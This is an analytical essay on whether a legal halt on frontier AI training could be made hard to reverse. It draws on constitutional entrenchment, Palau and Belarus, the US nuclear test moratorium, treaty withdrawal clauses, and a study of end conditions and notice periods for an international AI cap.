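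Palau is a Pacific archipelago that the United States administered for the United Nations after the Second World War. Its constitution, which took effect in 1981, bars the use, testing, storage or disposal of nuclear weapons unless three quarters of voters approve in a referendum. The American negotiator had asked the drafters to drop the clause because it could keep US warships out. They refused, and 92 percent of voters approved the draft in July 1979. A version that weakened the clause won only 31 percent that October (Slocum 1990, *The Last Trusteeship*).

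The United States then offered a Compact of Free Association, worth about $460 million in aid over fifteen years. In return it wanted military rights, including the right to bring in ships without saying whether they carried nuclear weapons. Palauans voted on versions of the Compact eight times.

| Vote | In favor of the Compact | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| February 1983 | 62% | 75% |
| September 1984 | 67% | 75% |
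| February 1986 | 72% | 75% |
| December 1986 | 65% | 75% |
| June 1987 | 67% | 75% |
| August 1987 | 73% | 75%, though the government claimed a majority was enough |
| February 1990 | 61% | 75% |
| November 1993 | 68% | More than 50% |

(In 1983 a separate question on nuclear materials won only 53 percent.)

After the 1983 vote and again in February 1986, Palau's government announced that the Compact had passed. Both times opponents sued, and the courts held that it needed 75 percent of the vote. After the June 1987 vote, the government put two thirds of its employees, nearly one thousand people, on unpaid leave, blaming a lack of money. Some of those workers turned on the Compact's opponents. Attackers firebombed homes and killed the father of one of the plaintiffs, and the chief justice withdrew from the case after threats to his family.

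The government then tried to change the rule. Admitting nuclear weapons required 75 percent of the vote, but amending the constitution required only a majority of the national vote and approval in three quarters of the states. In August 1987, 70 percent of voters backed an amendment exempting the Compact. The courts annulled it in 1988 because the government had not followed the correct procedure. But the appeal judges also found that the Compact and the constitution did conflict, which allowed for a properly adopted amendment.

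In November 1992, about 62 percent of Palau's voters approved an amendment exempting the Compact from the 75 percent rule. A year later they approved the Compact itself, with a smaller share of the vote than it had won in February 1986 or August 1987, when it failed. The exemption covers only the Compact and its related agreements, and the 75 percent rule still applies for every other purpose (Constitute Project, *Palau 1981 (rev. 1992)*, 1981).

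Palau's clause delayed a determined government and a much richer foreign power for about a decade, largely because the country's courts kept enforcing it. It eventually failed because the 75 percent rule could itself be changed through a less demanding amendment procedure. An AI amendment that let Congress suspend the ban by a three-quarters vote would not have this weakness, because repealing the amendment would still require ratification by 38 states. In countries with easier amendment procedures, drafters would have to write a harder one specifically for the ban.

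### Belarus drops its nuclear-free clause

Belarus inherited Soviet nuclear weapons and had sent the last of them to Russia by the end of 1996. Article 18 of its 1994 constitution stated the country's aim of becoming a nuclear-free zone and a neutral state. On 27 February 2022, three days after Russian troops invaded Ukraine, partly from Belarus, a referendum replaced that aim with a clause ruling out military aggression from Belarusian territory.

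Changing this part of the constitution required the support of more than half of all registered voters. The official result was 65.16 percent of registered voters in favor, or 82.86 percent of those who took part, according to the state news agency BelTA's *Final results of Belarus' referendum* (2022). Voters had to accept or reject all the amendments together. The package also strengthened the position of the president, Alexander Lukashenko, according to Euronews' *Belarus votes to ditch 'nuclear-free' status and cement Lukashenko in power* (2022). In *Referendum 2022*, two local rights groups, the Belarusian Helsinki Committee and Viasna, describe "the pervasive atmosphere of repression" around the vote. In 2023 Russia began moving tactical nuclear weapons into the country.

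On paper, Belarus's threshold was harder to meet than Palau's amendment rule, because everyone who did not vote counted against the change. But it gave little protection, since the government that wanted the change also ran the vote and had jailed or exiled much of the opposition.

### How long constitutions last

A constitutional ban also ends if the country replaces its constitution. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, estimates that half of national constitutions written since 1789 are gone within about nineteen years and only about a fifth reach the age of fifty. If a typical country wrote a twenty-year halt into its constitution, there would therefore be roughly even odds that the constitution would be replaced before the halt ended.

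Constitutions last much longer in some countries than in others. The US Constitution has been in force since 1789, while the People's Republic of China adopted its fourth in 1982. In the United States, a single amendment is more at risk than the whole constitution. The country has repealed only one of its 27 amendments, but this is weak evidence that an AI amendment would last. The one it repealed was the ban on alcohol, and most of the others set out rights or rules of government, which rarely put a particular industry out of business.

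Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton also found that constitutions tend to last longer when they are reasonably easy to amend. If people cannot change a rule they strongly dislike, they may ignore it or replace the whole document. This counts against making an AI ban as rigid as possible. A ban might survive longer if it allowed for adjustment, such as through a cap that Congress could lower or an orderly way to end the halt once researchers had solved the safety problems.

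### Clauses that nobody may amend

Some drafters have tried to rule out repeal entirely. Germany's constitution of 1949, for example, forbids amendments that would abolish democracy, the federal system or the protection of human dignity. In *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments* (2017), the constitutional scholar Yaniv Roznai found such **unamendable clauses** in 17 percent of the constitutions adopted between 1789 and 1944, and in more than half of those adopted between 1989 and 2013.

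Roznai defends these clauses by distinguishing the people's power to make a constitution from the power to amend it, which the constitution delegates to a legislature or another body. That body has to stay within the limits of its delegated power, so a court that annuls a forbidden amendment is enforcing a limit that the people set. The people can still replace the constitution altogether. Critics object that the people who set the limit may have died long ago.

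Courts disagree about whether they can review constitutional amendments. The German constitutional court accepts that it can. India's Supreme Court claimed a similar power in 1973, by seven votes to six, although the Indian constitution contains no unamendable clause. The French constitution forbids amending the republican form of government, but the country's Constitutional Council ruled in 2003 that it had no authority to review amendments. An unamendable AI ban in France would therefore depend on legislators choosing to respect it.

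Even a court with the power to defend a clause may decide not to. The constitution of Honduras limited presidents to one term and prohibited any amendment to that limit. In 2012 the Honduran congress dismissed four of the five judges in the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. In 2015 the chamber, with its new members, set the limit aside. Juan Orlando Hernández, who had led the congress during the dismissals, won a second term as president in 2017. A government determined to restart AI training could replace judges in the same way.

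The US Constitution has had two clauses of this kind. One still protects each state's equal vote in the Senate unless that state agrees to lose it. The other barred any amendment that would let Congress ban the import of slaves before 1808. This second clause held until it expired, and Congress banned the trade from the first day it could. In 1861 Congress also proposed an amendment that would have permanently protected slavery in the states from federal interference, but only a handful of states ratified it before the Civil War ended its chances of adoption.

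An AI amendment could copy the 1808 model and include a clause forbidding its own repeal for twenty years. Opponents might then try to repeal that clause first and the AI ban afterwards, unless the text protected both. American courts would probably not stop them. In the 1920 Prohibition cases, the Supreme Court rejected the challengers' argument that some changes were beyond the amending power. It has never struck down an amendment because of its content.

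### Proposals so far

Nobody appears to have proposed a constitutional limit on the training or capability of AI systems, in the United States or elsewhere. Existing constitutional proposals on AI deal with how people use it or with its legal status.

Greece has come closest to putting AI into a national constitution. In May 2026 its prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, proposed a clause under which AI "shall serve the freedom of the individual and the prosperity of society" (The Star's *Greece, birthplace of democracy, seeks to put humanity ahead of AI* (2026)). A court could hardly derive a cap on training from those words. Greek amendments have to pass two successive parliaments, at least one of them by three fifths. In September the current parliament sent the government's revision package to the next one, but no provision won three fifths of the vote (180 of 300), according to Skai.gr's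 *Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση* (2026). The next parliament will therefore have to approve any amendment by three fifths.

A Swiss initiative would require online platforms and companies that generate content with AI to protect people's fundamental rights (Swiss Federal Chancellery, 2026). In Minnesota, a bipartisan group of legislators wants to amend the state constitution to deny free-speech rights to AI (Bomboy, *Minnesota considers banning free-speech rights for artificial intelligence agents*, 2026). The conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck has drafted an amendment to the U.S. Constitution that would deny AI systems legal personhood (The Blaze, *18 months to dystopia*). In California, assembly member Maggy Krell planned to introduce a state constitutional amendment in December 2026 to stop AI from replacing human decisions in lawmaking (NPR, *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being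 used*, 2026).

Even Sanders and Casar chose an ordinary statute for their superintelligence ban. They were already unlikely to win the votes of 60 senators, so they had little reason to propose a constitutional amendment, which would need 67 senators and then ratification by 38 states.

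## The view that politics, not legal form, keeps commitments alive

Some legal scholars and political scientists think a commitment lasts when powerful people keep wanting it or would lose too much by ending it, and that its legal form matters much less. Prohibition fits this view. It was written into the Constitution, the strongest legal protection available in the United States, but voters turned against it and it was repealed within thirteen months of Roosevelt's election.

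Levinson (2011), a law professor at New York University, concludes in *Parchment and Politics* that constitutional status is "neither necessary nor sufficient" to make a policy hard to reverse. Officials can ignore or reinterpret a constitutional rule, while some ordinary statutes have become almost impossible to reverse. Levinson asks why anyone with power obeys a constitution at all. A popular president could ignore a constitutional limit on fighting a war that most voters support. Judges command no troops, so the lawyers' usual answer, that the courts would object, doesn't explain why presidents obey judges. James Madison had the same worry in the 1780s and called written limits on government mere "parchment barriers".

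Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, distinguish **formal entrenchment**, which makes the legal procedure for reversing a policy harder, from **functional entrenchment**, which makes reversal politically or practically harder. They borrow an example from the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule. A legislature that wants to keep bicycles out of a park can't pass an unrepealable ban, but it can replace the concrete paths with gravel. A later legislature that wanted the cyclists back would have to pay for new paths.

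Levinson and Sachs also give an example closer to an AI halt, in which a coalition passes strict climate rules and expects to lose power soon. It could seek a constitutional amendment, or it could issue tradeable emissions permits, which would give the companies that hold them a reason to defend the system. It could also try to drive polluting industries abroad, where they would have less influence on American politics. Levinson and Sachs think the coalition could treat these strategies as more or less interchangeable.

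### How a policy gains defenders

Older Americans were not a powerful political group before Congress created Social Security, the federal pension programme, in 1935. The pensions gave them a shared interest to defend and some of the means to organise. Franklin Roosevelt intended this and boasted that "no damn politician" could ever scrap it. Congress could still repeal the programme by ordinary statute, but hardly any politician dares to propose that.

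The agencies that run a policy can also defend it, since their staff and contractors depend on it and the groups they serve will lobby for them. Levinson cites research suggesting that Democrats in Congress passed the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 partly because they expected to lose the White House. The act's procedures made it harder for agencies under a Republican president to undo New Deal policies.

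People who have spent money adapting to a policy also have a reason to keep it. In 1978 Congress freed American airlines to set their own fares and routes, and the airlines rebuilt their businesses around that freedom. The industry also became less united, which made it harder for airlines to lobby for the old system, and Congress closed the agency that had run it. In *Reforms at Risk*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik argues that reforms last when they break up the old arrangements in this way and create a new set of interests.

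Finally, people get used to a policy and plan around it. After long enough they may stop thinking of it as a choice.

Laws do not automatically build the political support that keeps them in place. Patashnik and Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, compare Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, with the Tax Reform Act of 1986. Medicare soon had millions of patients who felt entitled to it. The tax reform closed loopholes to make the system simpler and more neutral, but it began to unravel within a few years. George H. W. Bush had been vice-president when it passed, yet as president he pushed for new corporate tax breaks. Most taxpayers gained too little from a simple tax code to fight for it, while each company that wanted a loophole had a lot to gain.

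An AI halt looks more like the tax reform. Its main benefit, a lower risk of catastrophe, would go to everyone, and nobody would receive a monthly cheque. Patashnik's book is about reforms of this kind, which serve the general public without the backing of powerful interest groups (Kelman 2008, *How to sustain reforms*).

Levinson also argues that decision-making bodies tend to outlast individual policies, because people who lose one decision may win the next and so have a reason to keep the body. A flat ban on large training runs may be harder to sustain, because it would produce the same losers every year. An agency that also licensed medical models and allocated computing power to scientists would sometimes give AI companies what they wanted, so they might be less eager to abolish it.

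### Thirty-four years without an American nuclear test

The United States carried out its last explosive nuclear test on 23 September 1992. The following month George H. W. Bush signed a spending act containing the Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell amendment. The amendment paused testing for nine months, allowed up to fifteen more tests before October 1996, and then banned underground tests "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test", in which case the prohibition would lift. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) notes that several countries have tested since then. Under the amendment's wording, the American ban ended when the first of them, India, tested in May 1998.

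The Senate rejected the test-ban treaty the following year. Since then, no statute or ratified treaty has specifically barred the United States from underground tests below 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Under international law, a country that has signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose before ratifying, but that duty ends once the country makes clear that it won't ratify. The first Trump administration said in 2018 that it would not seek ratification. It also said it would keep to the moratorium, as did the Biden administration in 2022.

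Bill Clinton did much to make this policy last. In 1993 he extended the pause, so the fifteen permitted tests never took place. He also started a programme to maintain the country's warheads without nuclear explosions. The weapons laboratories, which might otherwise have led the campaign for more tests, received supercomputers and experimental facilities instead. For the 2026 budget year, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the programme, asked for $4.2 billion for research and engineering alone. Since 2002 Congress has required the laboratory directors to assess the warheads every year. In August 2024 the agency's head said there were "no technical reasons" to test.

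The moratorium also suits American interests. The United States conducted 1,054 nuclear tests, more than all other countries combined, and has better computer models than its rivals. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, argues that if the United States resumed testing, Russia and China would follow and catch up.

Resuming nuclear tests would also take time. The government aims to be able to test within 24 to 36 months of a president's order, so a president who gave that order on the first day in office would probably wait until the third year of the term. Environmental and safety rules account for more of the delay than technical preparation does, and a president could waive many of them by declaring a national emergency.

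On 29 October 2025 Trump announced that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, and that the process would begin "immediately" (Axios' *Why the U.S. stopped testing nuclear bombs* (2025)). He may have meant very small explosions like those the US accuses Russia and China of secretly conducting. Seven weeks later, the Congressional Research Service still could not tell whether or how policy would change.

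In February 2026 the State Department accused China of conducting a low-yield nuclear test in June 2020. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by the head of a group that supports the treaty, calls the available seismic data inconclusive. On 30 September the US government set off an underground explosion in Nevada, but it used chemical explosives, and NNSA (2026) said the purpose was to get better at detecting other countries' hidden tests. In October the Arms Control Association still described an American nuclear test as a threat, one that faced substantial opposition from Congress and the public.

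The halt on nuclear testing has lasted more than three decades with very little law behind it, including more than eleven months after a president publicly ordered an end to it. This is good evidence that legal form is not essential, but weaker evidence that an AI halt could last in the same way, because nuclear tests cost the government money and nobody sold them. Developers sell frontier models and would lose future sales every year the halt continued.

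### A ban that Congress renews every year

The Dickey–Wicker amendment bars the federal health department from paying for research that creates or destroys human embryos. Two Republican congressmen, Jay Dickey and Roger Wicker, attached it to a spending bill in January 1996. It applies only to the money in the bill that carries it, so it would lapse if Congress left it out of one year's bill. Congress has renewed it every year since, including in 2009–10 and 2021–22, when Democrats held the White House and both chambers.

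Spending bills usually start from the previous year's text, so the amendment restricting federal funding for embryo research stays unless someone fights to remove it. Opponents of embryo research care a great deal about keeping it, and few legislators on the other side would delay the whole health budget over it. Supporters of an AI halt could use the same approach to stop federal agencies from paying for large training runs.

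The amendment has changed more in practice than its text suggests. In 1999 the health department's lawyers decided that it did not cover stem cells taken from embryos, as long as private money had paid for destroying the embryos. In August 2001 George W. Bush limited federal funding to cell lines that already existed, and Barack Obama lifted that limit in March 2009. Two days later, Obama signed a spending bill that renewed the amendment. A federal appeals court accepted the lawyers' reading in 2011. Scientists could therefore get federal money for stem-cell work without a repeal, which probably reduced the pressure for one.

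The amendment has also never applied to privately funded research. An AI halt would have to stop private companies, so it could not avoid a fight with them by exempting them.

### Five countries leave the landmine treaty

The Ottawa Convention of 1997, a ratified treaty with no end date, bans antipersonnel mines and required members to destroy their stockpiles. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all joined between 2003 and 2012. Russia, which borders all five, never did. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the five governments decided they might need mines to defend their borders, and in 2025 their parliaments voted to leave the treaty.

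| Country | Date of vote | For and against | Share of all members in favor | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 16 April 2025 | 66–14 | 66% | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 8 May 2025 | 107–0 | 76% | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 4 June 2025 | 81–1 | 80% | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 19 June 2025 | 157–18 | 79% | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland (lower house) | 25 June 2025 | 413–15 | 90% | 20 February 2026 |

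A harder exit procedure would have made little difference. All five of these countries would still have left if they had required two thirds of the votes cast, as the US Senate does to approve a treaty. Requiring two thirds of all members would have stopped only Latvia, which was one vote short.

The convention also prevents a country at war from completing its withdrawal until the fighting ends. Ukraine, a member since 2006, got around this in July 2025 by announcing that it was suspending the convention, although the convention has no provision for suspension.

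Nearly everyone in these parliaments had changed their minds because a neighbour that the treaty did not bind had become much more dangerous. Supporters of a strong treaty usually fear a different failure of legal form, in which a narrow majority overturns the work of a broad one. An AI halt could lose broad support in the same way if a country with enough chips stayed outside it, or if Washington came to believe that China was cheating.

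The five countries had also created a physical obstacle to using mines again. Finland and Poland had each destroyed about a million, so neither could lay any on the day it left the treaty. But mines are cheap and simple to make, and both governments soon announced plans to produce new ones.

### Who would defend a halt, and who would fight it

The opponents of a halt are easy to identify. AI developers, chip designers and cloud companies would lose sales, and their investors would lose the growth they had paid for. Military planners might want more capable systems, and patients' groups might blame the halt for delaying new drugs. Several of these groups already have money and lobbyists.

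The halt's defenders would be more scattered. Workers who expect better AI to replace them would probably be the largest group, and unions could organise some of them. Inspectors and suppliers of monitoring equipment would depend directly on the halt, but they would be few.

Some AI companies might also have reason to support the halt. Under the MIRI draft, they could keep running their existing models, while competitors would find it very hard to build a rival lawfully. This protection from competition would not make up for everything the owners of today's best models had hoped to earn, but they would lose it if the halt ended. Voters might reasonably resent a safety policy that made a few companies' products almost impossible to compete with.

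The moratorium on nuclear tests suggests a way to win over researchers. Clinton gave the weapons laboratories a large budget for work that made tests less necessary. Congress could similarly pay AI researchers to study the safety of existing models, with grants that last as long as the halt. Some researchers might still want larger models to study.

China's likely response would be another reason to keep the halt. Levinson notes that rivals can sustain cooperation when each expects the other to retaliate. An American president who believed that Chinese laboratories would restart within weeks would expect ending the halt to bring a race and perhaps no lasting advantage. That prospect would restrain a president who thought the race dangerous, but not one who expected to win it.

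### Closing data centres compared with a legal clause

Physical barriers delay a reversal even when the votes for it exist. A government that has scrapped its AI chips must replace them before it can train a large model. A rule that repeal needs sixty senators, by contrast, could hold for decades or fail in an afternoon, depending on who holds the seats.

How long a reversal takes depends on what happens to the chips. Suppose a company converts a data centre with 10,000 Nvidia H100s from training models to running existing ones. Each chip can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so together they can do about 4 × 10¹⁸. At that rate, the company could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations, ten times the cap in the MIRI draft, in about 29 days. Converting the data centre would therefore hardly slow a reversal once the inspectors had left.

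Closing the buildings but keeping the chips would not do much more. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 chips in a disused factory in Memphis in about four months. The draft's twelve-month notice period would hold a government back for longer, if the government respected it.

Destroying the chips would be a much more serious obstacle. Only a few factories can make the most advanced ones. If those factories had switched to other products, they would need months to switch back, and longer to produce chips in large numbers. If they had closed, building new ones would take years. A president who wanted to restart might then face a delay like the one for nuclear tests, and companies would have to invest billions before knowing whether the next election would bring the halt back.

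Even destroying equipment leaves the knowledge behind. Iran kept its scientists and some of its centrifuges under the 2015 nuclear deal, and after the deal broke down it enriched uranium further than it ever had. AI developers would likewise keep their researchers and algorithms, and better algorithms would let them use fewer chips.

Destroying chips would also be much harder to agree on than converting them. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per chip, compensating the owners of a million H100s would cost about $31 billion, and companies would fight harder against losing their equipment than against a limit on how they used it. Conversion would cost less and leave the owners with a business that could operate under the halt. A government would therefore have to choose between destruction, which would slow a reversal, and conversion, which would give the industry less reason to want one.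 It could get some of both benefits by letting owners keep their existing chips and stopping the production of new ones, since the old chips would wear out over several years.

### How law changes the politics

The main reply to Levinson and Patashnik is that the law helps shape interests. Chemical companies, for example, invested in substitutes for CFCs because they expected the statutory deadlines to hold. If an AI halt rested on an order that the next president could cancel, companies would have good reason to keep their chips and training teams ready. More of them might sell the chips and move their staff to other work if ending the halt required the votes of sixty senators. The legal form would then have helped create the interests that protected the halt.

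The two weak forms that lasted also relied on law more than they seem to. The moratorium on nuclear tests was not backed by a legal ban after 1998, but statutes funded the laboratories and required annual assessments. Dickey–Wicker is binding law in any year that Congress passes it, and it has lasted partly because spending bills carry old text forward. *Superstatutory Entrenchment* (2011) examines William Eskridge and John Ferejohn's broader theory that some major statutes become entrenched together with the agencies that Congress builds to run them.

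The law professor Josh Chafetz adds that self-interest is not the only reason people obey constitutions, because some feel morally obliged to accept what their community has decided. If that is right, a public vote in Congress could lead some people who had opposed a halt to feel bound by it, while a deal that a president announced on social media probably would not.

Levinson accepts much of this. He expects legal and political arrangements to become more stable with age, as people invest in them and get used to them. A new halt would lack that protection. Its opponents would be organised from the first day, while the businesses and habits that might sustain it would take years to develop. A rule that made repeal difficult would probably matter most during those early years.

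## The case against making a halt hard to reverse

Rules that protect a new halt from its opponents would also bind voters who never had a say in them. Thomas Jefferson thought no government had the right to do this. In a September 1789 letter to James Madison, he began from the principle that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use the world but may not burden it with debts and laws for the next.

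Jefferson also worked out how long a law could rightly last. From a French table of deaths by age, he calculated that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He argued that after about nineteen years, most of the people who could have agreed to a law were dead, and enforcing it became "an act of force, and not of right". Americans now live much longer, so the same calculation would probably give more than thirty years. A twenty-year halt would pass Jefferson's test today, but one lasting several decades might not.

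Jefferson argued that a later generation's power to repeal a law it dislikes is rarely simple to use, because representation is unequal, factions capture legislatures and bribery corrupts them. The filibuster gives his argument some force, since the 41 senators who could block the repeal of an AI ban might come from states with only about 11 percent of the country's people.

Madison, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (1790), doubted that the principle could work in practice. Some burdens, such as a debt that pays for repelling an invasion, benefit people who are not yet born, and Madison thought it fair to pass these on as long as later generations gained at least as much as they paid. Supporters of a halt would say that preventing human extinction easily meets that condition. He also feared that if property laws lapsed every nineteen years, property would lose value before each expiry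 date and people would fight over the new rules. He preferred to assume that people consent to an old law unless they object to it. That assumption would be hard to apply to a halt, because AI companies would object from the first day.

In 2002 Posner and Vermeule, the law professors who devised the gravel-path example, argued that Congress should be free to entrench a statute, so that later Congresses could repeal it only by, say, a two-thirds vote. Congress already limits its successors when it borrows money or signs long contracts, and they saw no good reason to treat voting rules differently. The main worry about their proposal is that a party about to lose power could lock in its policies by a bare majority. Two other law professors, John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport, answered that passing an entrenched law should take as large a vote as repealing it. By that standard, if ending a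 halt would take 67 votes in the Senate, passing it should too.

### If the danger passes

A halt could also outlast the danger that justified it, and each unnecessary year would deprive the public of medicines, scientific results and economic growth. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue that the United States would be "foolish" to accept any binding limits on AI. They ask who would decide what counts as "safe" when people disagree about this even within one country. They also expect authoritarian governments to cheat. If they are right, a country that could not leave quickly would suffer most.

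Governments have little experience of planning a regulation's end when they write it. *Regulatory Exit* (2015), an article by two law professors, calls exit a "largely unexplored" part of how agencies govern. Planning the end of a halt would require a test for when large training runs had become safe, and that test could easily be wrong.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a case in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a model with a new defence against misuse. None of them succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on every question within five days. If passing the first test had been enough to end a halt, the halt would have ended too early. Companies would also have a strong incentive to satisfy the wording of a test without making their models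 safe, and someone who wanted the halt to continue could stage accidents.

### Why governments want a way out

Governments nearly always leave themselves a way out of international agreements. Koremenos (2016), in the chapter *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, found withdrawal clauses in 70 percent of a random sample of agreements. Escape clauses, which let a state suspend particular duties without leaving, appeared in 19 percent, including some that also had withdrawal clauses. Only 13 agreements, about 6 percent, had neither clause and no end date. According to the book's opening chapter, *(Re)discovering the continent*, more than 80 percent of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones had a fixed term.

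The uncertainty that leads governments to prefer fixed terms also makes them want a way to leave, so a halt with no exit might never attract the members it needs.

But states that want an exit do not necessarily want a quick one. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, examined 619 environmental agreements signed between 1994 and 2014. About 34 percent required exactly twelve months' notice, just over a quarter required less and 2 percent required more. The other 36 percent gave no notice period. Between 2004 and 2014, compared with agreements requiring exactly a year's notice, the odds that a state would sign were about ten times higher for those requiring more and about a sixth as high for those requiring less. Long notice periods may attract members by assuring each that the others won't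 leave suddenly.

The tenfold figure is based on only about a dozen agreements, and in the previous decade agreements with long notice periods got fewer signatures. So the study can't show which notice period would be best for a halt, but it gives little support to the idea that states insist on being able to leave quickly.

An easy exit might also weaken the agreement itself. In the economic model of *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (2018), the possibility that a country will leave lowers the best initial level of cooperation. Governments that expected others to drop out of a halt might agree only to a looser cap.

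### Finke's search for an end condition

Finke's paper, presented at a workshop in July 2026, is the most detailed study of how a halt should end. It assumes that the NATO countries and China have capped the computing power used in training, while a few weaker states have stayed out. Members cannot switch off one another's chips, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations.

Unlike the MIRI draft, Finke's scenario has no ban on research, so AI would keep improving under the cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year. If that continued for five years, a training run at the cap would achieve as much as a run about 240 times larger would have at the start. Finke is therefore planning how to end a slowdown more than how to end a full halt.

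He first looked for models in eight agreements on weapons and the environment. None specified what would show that the treaty had achieved its purpose. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member could leave.

| Agreement | Duration | Notice to leave | Who has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least until the end of 1936 | 2 years | Japan, which ended it for everyone |
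| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years at first, now unlimited | 3 months | North Korea, though many members dispute this |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | 6 months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | 3 months | Nobody |
| Ozone convention and Montreal Protocol, 1985 and 1987 | No end date | 1 year, after the first 4 years | Nobody |
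| START, 1991 | 15 years, renewable | 6 months | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | No end date | 1 year, after the first 3 years | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Unlimited | 12 months | Nobody |

(Finke gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its text requires three.)

Most of the weapons treaties allow a member to leave only if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The member decides for itself whether this has happened, so the wording restrains it very little. When George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, he cited the threat of missile attacks by terrorists and hostile states.

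Leaving out an exit clause would not necessarily bind members permanently either. Under the 1969 convention on the law of treaties, members can always end an agreement by unanimous consent. In rare cases, one member can also withdraw because circumstances have changed fundamentally. Finke thinks this ground for withdrawal might apply if an outsider gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members had.

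Finke then used four criteria to grade seven possible conditions for raising the cap. Accuracy, which he considers most important, is how well a condition tracks the real danger when people are trying to game it. Sovereignty, which he ranks second, is how free members remain to change their minds. Verifiability is how easily members can agree that the condition holds, and precedent is whether similar conditions have worked before. The order rests on the assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

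| Condition for raising the cap | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, so all members must agree | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Enough progress on safety | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
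| Conditions that a new body sets later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

Progress on safety is the only condition with a high grade for accuracy, but there is no agreed way to measure it. A council of experts could estimate the chance that unrestricted development would cause a catastrophe within, say, 25 years. But governments might reject its answer because they worry about different dangers or are willing to take more risk. The council could instead judge whether researchers had solved a list of specific problems, such as proving mathematically that an AI system will obey safety rules. Many developers think such proofs are out of reach.

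The other conditions for ending the halt have simpler faults. A few years without accidents would be weak evidence that much larger models were safe. If the halt could end only once a joint global project existed, any country whose participation was required could prolong it by refusing to join.

### A five-year term

Finke recommends that the agreement last five years. During that time, the members would create an organisation to propose conditions for raising the cap. The conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the conditions by the end of the fifth year, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could leave earlier, on four months' notice, because of extraordinary events.

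Finke took the idea for this design from the ozone agreements. The 1985 convention mainly committed its members to research, and the Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years later. AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins, so Finke would impose the limits at once and postpone only the conditions for lifting them.

This is a reasonable response to how little anyone knows today, but it leaves the question of accuracy for later. It also strengthens the position of any member that wants the halt to end, because that member could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait for the agreement to expire. Finke suggests that the consent of only some members might be enough, but the United States and China would almost certainly both insist on being among them. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially and still be too short.

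A fixed term also lets AI companies know when to prepare for larger training runs and when to lobby. If Congress copied the term into the American ban as a sunset clause, 41 senators could end the ban by filibustering its renewal, whereas without the clause the same number could preserve it by filibustering a repeal.

Congress passed the federal ban on assault weapons in 1994 with a sunset clause that set a ten-year limit. In March 2004, 52 senators voted to extend the ban, but the extension was part of a bill that the Senate then rejected. The ban lapsed that September, although Congress had never voted to repeal it.

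### Four months' notice or twelve

Finke bases the four-month notice period on a scenario in which a state outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre. Members would need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead. The fastest planned schedule for a gigawatt-scale frontier data centre was twelve months, but one company had completed a frontier facility in about four, and Finke chose the shorter time. He would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI.

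The result depends heavily on the level of the cap. Finke assumes a cap that takes about as much compute to reach as one American data centre contributes to a frontier training run today. The MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is far lower. A thousand H100 chips could reach it in about a month, and an outsider might fit them into an existing building. Under that cap, even four months' notice could be too long to keep the members ahead. Stopping the outsider from getting the chips would protect the members better than any notice period.

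Finke's calculation also accounts only for what the departing state needs. The remaining members would want time to change that state's mind, inspect its data centres and prepare a response.

Other agreements usually require more than four months' notice, which falls at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in the 86 agreements analysed in *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010). According to Peacock and colleagues, that study also found that governments tend to choose longer notice when members have strong incentives to cheat. An AI halt would create very strong incentives to cheat, which suggests a longer notice period than average. However, the data only record what governments chose, so they cannot show which periods worked best.

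### The withdrawal article in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft sets no end date and requires twelve months' notice to withdraw. It uses the familiar test of extraordinary events, but it demands much more than usual of a departing state. During the notice period, the state must either move its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment abroad to a place under approved control or permanently disable them. Inspectors would check that the state could no longer build dangerous AI.

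The other members would still watch the state after it left. If credible evidence showed that it was trying to build superintelligence, they could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes.

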